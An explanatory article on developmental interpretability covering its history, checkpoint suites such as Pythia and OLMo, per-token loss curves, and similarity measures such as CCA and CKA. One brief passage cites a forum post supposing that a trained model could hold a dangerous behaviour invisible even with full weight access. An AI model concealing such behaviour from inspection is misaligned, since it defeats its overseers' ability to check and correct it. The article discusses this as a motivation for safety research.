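# Developmental interpretability: how structure forms inside neural networks during training

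## What is developmental interpretability, and where did it come from?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a network between its input and its output, and most of it starts from the finished model. Developmental researchers also examine earlier copies of the network and look for when each part of its internal structure appeared. The name also refers more narrowly to a research program that four researchers announced in July 2023 and based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics.

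### Weights, checkpoints and circuits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that follows, so lower is better. Training starts with random weights and reduces the loss by gradient descent. At each step, a program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss on a sample of text, then makes those changes. Each step usually draws a new random sample, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step.

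Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. A circuit is a set of these components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test whether a component matters through ablation, in which they remove or replace its output and measure how much the model's predictions get worse.

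The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Kowalska" and, a page later, "Ada" again. The induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Kowalska". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it, so the induction head can search for the token marked "Ada". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified such heads using a string of random tokens followed by its repetition. A head qualifies if, during the repetition, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes that token more likely. Memorized phrases don't help predict random tokens, so a head that passes must be applying a general rule.

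### The case for watching training

The main hypothesis of developmental interpretability is that structure in a neural network is easier to find and understand while it forms than after training. Some structures form one after another during training, but the finished model contains every structure at once, with nothing to show which parts formed together or which still affect its behavior.

Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, had argued much of this before the 2023 program existed. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she compared analyzing finished models to studying biology without evolution. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but is idle by the end. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she described neurons in image classifiers that respond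 strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improves if researchers intervene during training to stop such neurons from developing, although anyone looking at the trained network would guess that it needs them.

Ablating a neuron (switching it off) in a finished model does not fully remove the problem, because the neuron may interact with so many other parts of the model that ablating it breaks things it has no specific role in. The timing of changes during training provides further evidence. In one masked language model (a model trained to fill in missing words), Saphra and her collaborators saw a type of internal structure develop, and immediately afterwards the model improved quickly on difficult points of grammar. Saphra acknowledges that this is still only a correlation and that causal claims need interventions. She also grants that some simple claims about a trained model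 can be made without studying how it was trained.

Another reason to study training is specific to AI safety. The forum post *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* raised the possibility that a finished model might hold a dangerous behavior that even full access to its weights would not reveal.

### Two papers from 2022

The founders of the program named two works from the AI company Anthropic as their main motivating examples. In the first, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers over training and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short window early in training, when the training loss also had a bump. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this ability as the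 loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. The evidence that the heads cause the improvement was strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

The other work, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), trained tiny networks to compress a list of input features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, the network stores more of them than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition. With five features and two dimensions, for instance, the features settle at the corners of a pentagon.

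Elhage and colleagues also looked briefly at training, tracking what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. The fractions jumped between a few fixed values, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps of this kind. This was a guess from toy networks, and they said it was very unclear how far their results carried over to real ones. But if learning is a series of discrete events, researchers can hope to list the events and study them one at a time.

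### The 2023 agenda

In June 2023, a summit brought together researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and specialists in singular learning theory. It began with a week of tutorials, followed by a week of research talks in Berkeley. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed singular learning theory over more than two decades. It describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different settings of the weights give the same function. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, and updates it as data come in. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, presented the theory as a promising approach to alignment because it bears on how large networks behave.

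Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) then set out the program on 12 July in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure emerges in phase transitions (rapid qualitative changes) to organize interpretability around them. They argued that these transitions clearly occur, that they are easy to spot because measurable quantities change sharply, and that they may be much the same across networks, as organs are across mice. They also conjectured, more boldly, that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in the strict sense of singular learning theory.

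The modest aim was to detect structural changes and trace them to a subset of the weights, so that researchers would know when and where to apply other interpretability tools. Ideally, developers could intervene before a dangerous structure formed. The most ambitious aim was to use the sequence of transitions as a record of how the network was built, from which researchers might infer the "program" it runs.

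Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that this could fail in several ways. Only a few large structures might form in transitions, while everything else accumulates gradually. Transitions might happen almost constantly, with no way to tell which ones are important. A single transition might involve most of the network, which would leave researchers no better off than before. Or the structures might be so isolated from one another that understanding each one would not be enough to understand the whole. Earlier experiments offered some reassurance about the size of transitions, because they had shown that networks can perform excellently even when training is restricted to changing the weights within a very low-dimensional subspace.

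They also said what they would test. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* promised six months of sanity checks:

- complete the analysis of transitions in the toy model of superposition, then do the same for induction heads;
- take further networks, from vision to code, whose final structure was already known, and search their training for transitions using the loss and quantities from singular learning theory;
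- examine the checkpoints at those transitions and compare what they contain with the structure at the end.

New and finer measuring tools would come after that. The team expected to know by the end of the six months whether the approach "has legs".

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed the post, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. She thought explaining generalization (how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data) was more important, and that singular learning theory might do this with or without phase transitions. She also pointed out that the theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, while real networks learn by SGD.

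### Three meanings of "phase transition"

That gap makes the term ambiguous. In October 2023 the founders set up a nonprofit, Timaeus, to pursue the program, and a reader of the announcement asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. The reader noted that many loss curves are S-shaped, but that the formation of induction heads might produce such a curve merely because several components are learning jointly. The reader wanted people to say which notion of phase transition they meant, and the exchange distinguished three.

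The weakest is a description of the loss curve: a plateau, a steep fall, another plateau. It implies nothing about the cause.

A dynamical phase transition happens when the path SGD takes through the space of weights goes from being dominated by one critical point to being dominated by another. A critical point is a place where the slope of the loss is zero. In clear cases, the loss plateaus while each critical point dominates, though the plateaus may be hard to see in larger networks.

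A Bayesian phase transition is a change in the posterior, and SGD plays no part in it. As the number of training samples n grows, the posterior shifts suddenly from one region of weight space to another. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, give the rule. Up to smaller terms, each region has a free energy

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

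where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The posterior settles where F is lowest. Since n grows much faster than log n, a simple region with a higher loss can win while data are scarce, and a more complex, more accurate region wins later. In a toy model with six features and two dimensions, the pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7, the hexagon a loss of 0.048 and a coefficient of 8.5. More data therefore favor the hexagon. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the main transition that the theory predicts did occur.

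They then tracked SGD training on the same model. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in estimated complexity, so the training path also ran from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. On this basis they hypothesized that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian transition "standing behind" it. In their reply to the reader, the founders conceded that nobody had yet shown that Bayesian transitions occur in networks beyond toy size, though they were fairly confident that they do.

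### From watching development to linking data and structure

By early 2025, Timaeus treated development as one part of a broader agenda. Looking back on its first full year, it reported that small transformers do learn in stages, as the 2023 post had predicted, and that quantities from singular learning theory can mark boundaries between stages that the loss curve doesn't show. But its agenda now rested on what it called the S4 correspondence, which connects four kinds of structure. Patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape (the loss at every possible setting of the weights), the landscape shapes the path of training, and the path determines which algorithms end up inside the model. Timaeus remarked that researchers can also apply singular learning theory to a network without studying its development.

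Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain why it matters for safety how training data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure shapes its behavior. Two networks can score equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently on new inputs. Current alignment methods mostly work by choosing training data, which determines internal structure only indirectly. Learning also trades off loss against complexity, so with limited data it may favor a simple solution that roughly fits the developers' intent over a complex one that fits it exactly. The paper therefore proposes two tasks, which are identifying the structure in trained models and "patterning", or using data to shape that structure.

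Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to argue that AI may need theory even if trial and error has served it well so far. Tinkerers built steam engines without much theory until higher pressures began to kill people and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. This is evidence that theory can become necessary, but not that this particular theory will be the one needed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also accept that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach.

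### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus began with a $142,000 grant and a core team of Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. They worked on an agenda that the mathematician Daniel Murfet had established. By early 2025 Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year.

In June 2026 its researchers and members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, founded a much larger nonprofit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under the name Sequent. Two weeks later Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and head of the new organization, announced that it would be called Resolution because a formal verification startup was already using the name Sequent. The new name refers in part to resolution of singularities, a technique from the branch of mathematics on which Watanabe's theory rests.

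Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants to find principled reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well under controlled conditions will also behave well outside them. It is pursuing several lines of research at once, any of which could fail. It relies heavily on AI to speed up the work and plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Singular learning theory has a limited part in this. The founders expect it to reveal the "knobs", such as when in training to intervene, and look to other research to decide how to set them. They also chose to stay outside the AI companies, which puts a program that depends on checkpoints at some disadvantage, since they say working inside one would have made it easier to see into training.

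Coefficient Giving has since awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power Resolution needs. The full award is about sixty times what Timaeus had for 2025, but it supports the whole portfolio, and none of it is for large training runs.

### Work outside singular learning theory

Much of the research on checkpoints comes from people who do not use Watanabe's theory, including both of the 2022 teams. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* acknowledged in a footnote that the basic idea was not new and credited Saphra, among others. In the comments, Hoogland said the main difference from Saphra's proposal was the emphasis on phase transitions as Watanabe's theory describes them.

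Other researchers came to study checkpoints through their work on circuits. Researchers usually analyze a circuit at a single checkpoint, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines whether such an account remains true if training continues. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, uses "developmental interpretability" for this whole body of work. The methods reviewed include probes, which are small classifiers used to predict a given property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. Researchers can apply the same probe to successive checkpoints to see when the property becomes readable, although a successful probe does not prove that the network uses that property.

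## Which training runs can be studied, and what do losses on single tokens show?

Developmental research needs checkpoints, but most developers publish only the final weights. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues found no existing family of language models with a training record good enough for research. Some models in the OPT family came with only two checkpoints, and some in the BLOOM family with eight. The team therefore trained its own models, which much of the research on checkpoints still uses.

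### Pythia and its repeat runs

The original Pythia suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). Biderman and colleagues trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Every run took 143,000 steps at about 2.1 million tokens per step, for a total of 300 billion tokens. Each run has 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step to the end.

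Models of every size are trained on the same text in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs the batch for any step, so researchers can work out what text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether a passage's place in the training order affects the chance that a model memorizes it, and found that it doesn't. They also found that after step 65,000, nearly halfway through training, accuracy in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had appeared in the training text. Smaller models showed little sign of this.

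With only one run per configuration, researchers can't tell whether a change is typical or an accident of the random seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 checkpoints along with the shuffled data for each run. Most of the runs developed similarly. But each new seed changed both the starting weights and the contents of the batches, so the suite can't show which causes a difference between runs.

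### Longer runs and later stages

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the records of much longer runs in its OLMo family. For one 16-layer model, *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 checkpoints. The fullest record is for a newer pair of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. Ai2 trained these models first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents. It released the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. Repeating such a run with other seeds would be expensive, because the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and cost roughly $2.75 million.

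Ai2 also saved checkpoints from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Few public runs cover these stages in detail. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists only six intermediate checkpoints and the final model for the assistant version of OLMo 2 7B, which is from the previous generation.

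Some researchers have produced their own records instead. In *EvoLM* (2025), Qi, Nie and colleagues trained more than 100 models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters to compare choices made at each stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started from OLMo 2 1B at the end of its main pretraining and reran the next stage in Ai2's published data order, except for passages it deliberately replaced. The study then post-trained the model, saving it every 1,000 updates during supervised fine-tuning, every 500 during preference tuning and every 200 steps during reinforcement learning.

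### Why early checkpoints must be close together

Many of the changes that interest developmental researchers happen in the first one or two percent of a run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested five Pythia runs on the repeated random tokens used to identify induction heads. At step 512, the models' loss was only 0.022 nats lower on the repetition than on the first copy. At step 1,000, it was 9.7 nats lower. (Lowering the loss by one nat multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7.) All five runs made this jump between the same two checkpoints, and the suite has no checkpoints in between.

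Even checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can be too sparse. Researchers studying how Pythia-160M completes sentences such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Lisa gave the ring to" found a period in training when the model did worse than chance, favoring the wrong name. The released checkpoints were too far apart to show the shape of this dip, so the team retrained the model and saved it every 50 steps through the period. Performance was lowest at step 2,850, according to the model page *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*.

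Most other suites start saving checkpoints later or save them less often. He, Shen and colleagues needed checkpoints from around step 1,000 for *Learning to Read Out* (2026), and reviewed the alternatives to Pythia. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, and Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000. Wide spacing matters less for slow changes later in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared nine models from several suites at intervals of about 20 billion tokens, which is enough to follow skills that take hundreds of billions of tokens to develop. In a Pythia run, however, the first such interval covers about 9,500 steps, so the appearance of induction heads and the dip below chance would both fall inside it.

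### What weights alone leave out

A checkpoint that contains only weights is enough to run the network on any text, measure its losses and ablate its components, but not to continue the original training run. Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it, a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next change. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that training can't restart properly without this optimizer state, which also takes up most of the space in a full checkpoint, so developers who want smaller files have a reason to leave it out.

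Researchers can continue training from the weights alone, but the first updates will differ from those of the original run. This matters most for experiments that branch from a checkpoint, such as those testing whether a circuit would have formed without a certain kind of text. If the branch develops differently, the restart may be part of the cause.

EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has published some of its raw training files. *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains the files for one of the PolyPythias runs, including the optimizer state. EleutherAI has released the same kind of files for all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B.

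Published records can also contain mistakes. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints were exact duplicates. The study discarded both checkpoints in each pair because there was no way to tell which step the weights came from.

### Following one token through training

The simplest use of a series of checkpoints is to run each one on the same text and record the loss at every position. If a checkpoint gives probability p to the token that comes next, the loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6 nats, and a probability of 50% gives 0.7. Plotting these losses across checkpoints gives a separate curve for each token in its context, so the same word in two sentences has two curves. Drawing the curves requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

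In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023) tracked the loss on single tokens during the training of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models learn faster, so the team compared models when they had reached the same average loss. At the same loss, models of different sizes had improved most on largely the same tokens. The loss on other tokens had stayed flat, or had risen before falling again. A model's average loss was therefore a good predictor of which tokens it had learned, whatever its size.

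Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the loss on one million unseen tokens through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, at similar times in different runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them later. They first learned n-grams, which are short sequences of n tokens, and then slowly refined their predictions for rarer n-grams. Chang and Bergen had reported in 2022 that language models first predict words according to their overall frequency, and then according to the frequency of word pairs.

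Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found a similar order outside language. They made artificial data that matched the training set in simple statistics, such as averages and correlations, and was otherwise as random as possible. Early in training, the networks relied on these simple statistics and did well on the artificial data. They later lost this ability as they came to rely on details that the data lacked.

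### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

The average loss can decline smoothly even if the loss on each token drops suddenly. For example, suppose each of 800 tokens has a loss of 5 nats until the model learns it and 1 nat afterward. Each drop happens in a single step, but the drops come at different times and become rarer as training goes on.

| Step | Tokens still to be learned | Average loss (nats) |
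|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 5.00 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 3.00 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 2.00 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 1.50 |
| 16,000 | 50 | 1.25 |

Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the model learns one token about every ten steps, and each lowers the average loss by only 0.005 nats. The average follows the smooth curve 1 + 4,000/t, where t is the step, even though no single token's loss falls smoothly. The average would look the same if all 800 tokens improved gradually together, so the average alone doesn't show which happened.

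Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested on real text what Elhage and colleagues had guessed from toy networks, that smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain scaling laws, the regularity by which average loss falls as a power of training time, data or model size. In their main experiment they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. To the loss curve of each validation token i they fitted an S-shaped step:

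$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The learning time τ is the middle of the drop, Δ is its size, λ is its steepness, and ℓ with the label "post" is the loss after it. When Wang and colleagues shifted the curves so that all the drops lined up, the average drop had nearly the same shape for early tokens as for late ones. They could therefore replace every token's own drop with a single typical one, g, and keep only the distribution of learning times, p(τ). The speed at which the average loss falls is then approximately

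$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

This means the average loss falls quickly when the model is learning many tokens. The measured learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. The formula reproduced how fast the real loss curve fell. It also worked in 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 with different model sizes, up to about 6 billion parameters.

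The match is partly a result of the method, because Wang and colleagues took the learning times from the same losses they then reconstructed. They also fitted one step to each token, which produces a step even when the curve has two drops or declines slowly. The match does show that differences in the shape of the drops hardly affect the average.

An experiment with artificial data is better evidence that the distribution of learning times determines the shape of the loss curve, because the researchers controlled how hard the examples were. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common. The model learned shorter expressions first, and its average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following the power law seen with real text.

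The order of learning in the large run fits the earlier studies. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics, and code last. It also learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that need a long context. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues gave more weight to samples with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the validation loss then fell 11% faster.

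### Breakthroughs that the average hides

When a model acquires a new ability, the loss may drop at the same time on all the tokens that depend on it. Suppose that 8 of the 800 tokens in the example are closing quotation marks, and that the model learns to predict all of them at step 3,000. If the loss on each falls by 4 nats, the average over all 800 tokens falls by only 0.04 nats, which is easy to miss on a noisy curve. A separate plot of the eight tokens would show the sudden 4-nat drop clearly.

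This only works if someone already suspects that closing quotation marks belong together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such groups without choosing them in advance. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in loss according to the directions in which the weights moved, then groups examples whose losses changed similarly along the same direction. One training step can lower a token's loss through movement in one direction and raise it through movement in another, and an ordinary loss curve shows only the sum. On artificial arithmetic and on natural language, the method found groups that corresponded to recognizable skills. Such a group is a good place to look for a new circuit, but the method doesn't identify the components that produce the skill.

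### When the loss goes back up

Loss curves for single tokens don't always go down. Some rise, so Wang and colleagues let the steps they fitted to the curves go up as well as down. Whole abilities can also decline. Howe scored how strongly the best attention head in Pythia-70M behaved like an induction head. The score reached 0.93 early in training and had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to earlier findings that small models "saturate" late in training because their internal states have too few dimensions for the predictions they have to make.

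The loss on a token can rise without the model losing anything useful. A model that predicts each word only from the one before it does well where the most common next word is correct. As it learns to use more of the context, it may give that word a lower probability in some of these cases while improving elsewhere. This is one way to interpret the result of Belrose and colleagues, whose networks got worse on artificial data while getting better at their real task.

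These reversals also make it harder to say when a model learned something. Howe at first counted an ability as present once it reached half of its highest value in that run. An extreme value late in one run raised this threshold and gave the wrong point in training, so Howe switched to a fixed threshold. Researchers still have to decide how to treat a curve that crosses the fixed threshold, falls back and crosses it again.

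### What a token's loss cannot show

A loss curve shows how well a model predicts a token, but not how it does so. Suppose a model gives "Kowalska" a probability of 80% after the second "Ada" in a text. An induction head might be copying the name from earlier in the text, or the model might have memorized it from its training data. In both cases the loss is 0.22 nats. If the model switched from memory to copying during training and the probability stayed the same, the curve would be flat. Tests on repeated random tokens can separate these two explanations, but researchers must think of both before they can design such a test.

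Bracket matching poses the same problem. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied it in Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints. The standard solution is to track the most recent bracket still open, and some transformers do this by attending to that bracket. Other trained networks solve the task without such attention, so Ji and colleagues intervened on components of Pythia-1B to find out what it does.

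Poor predictions can be just as misleading. At the end of training, Pythia-1B predicted the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time, but in most of its errors it opened a new bracket, which was often also allowed. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four types of closing bracket, the model ranked the right one first at 86% of positions.

The date of a drop in loss can also be misleading, because a model may represent information internally before it can use it to predict tokens. A transformer converts its final internal state into token probabilities using a matrix called the readout, which must also be learned. He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are". By step 512, a probe could identify the subject as singular or plural from the internal state almost every time, but the model's accuracy in choosing between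 "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. In Pythia-1B, replacing the readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss on ordinary text by 1.5 nats, with no change to the internal states.

He and colleagues then trained small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster-learning readout closed the gap between internal state and output sooner. Early in training, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 2.08 nats lower than the model with the slowest, but by the end all the models were within 0.06 nats of one another. The team ran each setting only once and at one small size. Still, in these runs the readout's learning speed affected when predictions improved but had little effect on the final loss. An early drop in a token's loss may therefore come from the readout learning to use information that is already in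 the network's internal state.

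## How are checkpoints compared, and can a whole run be summarised?

The loss on a token can stay flat while a network changes how it arrives at its prediction. To find such changes, researchers run two checkpoints on the same inputs and compare the activations, the values that a layer's neurons output. Comparing each neuron with the same-numbered neuron at the other checkpoint can show a large change even when the network's function hasn't changed.

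Comparing checkpoints neuron by neuron can mislead, because the next layer uses only weighted sums of the neurons' activations. Suppose training multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and multiplies the next layer's weights by its inverse. Every neuron now behaves differently, but the weighted sums are the same. The problem is worse between separate runs, because nothing makes neuron 7 play the same role in both.

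### Canonical correlation

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, avoided matching neurons. They treated each neuron as the list of its activations over a dataset, and a layer as all the lists one can build from weighted sums of its neurons. Let the matrix X hold one checkpoint's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average. Let Y hold the same for the other checkpoint. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly:

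$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,v}\ \text{corr}(Xw,\,Yv)$$

Canonical correlation analysis then finds the next most strongly correlated pair among sums uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average of the correlations, although the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that some studies average their squares. Before computing the correlations, SVCCA keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most, enough to account for 99% of the variance, because many of the remaining directions are mostly noise.

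Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that a plain average still gives unimportant directions too much influence. Their projection-weighted CCA uses

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

where h is the list of activations along the i-th direction, scaled to length one, and x is the list for neuron j. A direction that accounts for more of the original activations gets more weight.

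Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of either layer. SVCCA does so only if the transformation leaves the same directions above the 99% cut. The projection-weighted CCA score is guaranteed to stay the same only if all activations are multiplied by the same constant, because its weights depend on the individual neurons.

### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any measure with CCA's invariance gives the same score whatever the network has learned, if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. They also thought that the variance along a direction carries information, which these measures ignore. Gradient descent learns faster along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different random weights tend to agree on them.

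Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts by measuring how similar each pair of inputs is at each checkpoint. It then compares the two sets of similarities. In its linear form this reduces to

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA doesn't change if one rotates or reflects the activations, which includes reordering the neurons, or multiplies them all by one constant. It does change if one stretches some directions more than others.

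A layer with two neurons and four input words is enough to show the difference. Each pair in the table gives the two neurons' activations, and the scores compare each checkpoint with checkpoint A.

| Checkpoint | cat | cats | dog | dogs | Mean CCA | Projection-weighted CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3, −1 | −3, 1 | −3, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3 | −1, 3 | 1, −3 | −1, −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
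| C | 1, 3 | 1, −3 | −1, 3 | −1, −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| D | 3, 1 | 3, −1 | −3, −1 | −3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

At checkpoint A, the first neuron separates cats from dogs and the second separates singular from plural. At checkpoint B, the neurons have swapped roles. Each neuron's activations at B have zero correlation with its activations at A, but all three measures correctly give 1.

At C, the first neuron still marks the animal and the second still marks number, but the sizes of their activations have changed, so "cat" is now closer to "dog" than to "cats". CCA ignores this change because the same information is present. For CKA, the numerator is 12² + 12² = 288 and the denominator is 36² + 4² = 1,312, which gives 0.22. CCA is useful for comparing what information a layer holds, while CKA is useful for comparing which inputs it represents as similar.

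Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures by training ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, and the CCA measures were right between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. On transformers, however, every measure did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best, so the case for CKA is weaker for language models than these percentages suggest.

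### When CKA misleads

At checkpoint D, the second neuron no longer separates singular from plural and instead groups "cat" with "dogs". The layer has lost the distinction entirely, yet CKA is 0.99. This happens because CKA compares every principal direction of one layer with every principal direction of the other and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances, as Kornblith and colleagues' algebra shows. In the example, the animal direction has nine times the variance of the number direction, so it counts 81 times as much. A new structure that adds a small signal to a layer could therefore form during training with almost no effect on CKA.

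A few extreme inputs can have a similar effect. If we compare one neuron from each checkpoint, CKA is the squared correlation between their activations. If those activations are all 1 or −1 on 1,000 tokens and are uncorrelated, CKA is zero. Adding a single token on which both neurons output 100 raises CKA to 0.83.

CKA also comes out too high when there are few inputs. Two layers of p neurons with unrelated random activations on n inputs score about p/(n + p), so 512 neurons and 512 inputs give about 0.5. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this bias. The standard correction leaves out each input's similarity to itself. This also removes most of the effect of one extreme token, but not of several similar extreme tokens. Large directions also still dominate the score. Researchers can guard against these last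 two problems by repeating the comparison without the most extreme tokens and the largest directions.

### Which layers settle first?

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final state. In two image classifiers, layers nearer the input generally settled earlier, except for the very top layers. This order comes partly from the method, because a layer's activations depend on every earlier layer. A change near the input can alter the activations of later layers whose weights have stopped changing.

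Raghu and colleagues got stronger evidence by freezing layers one after another during training, starting nearest the input. This saved computation, and the networks did better on new images. The early layers had evidently finished most of their useful learning by the time they were frozen.

Results for language models are more mixed. Morcos and colleagues studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, and found that lower layers settled first. In a deeper LSTM, the pattern changed noticeably when they replaced the weighted average with a plain one. They also found that directions that stabilized early stayed stable, while many others kept changing long after performance had leveled off. A layer may therefore settle only in the part that matters for the task.

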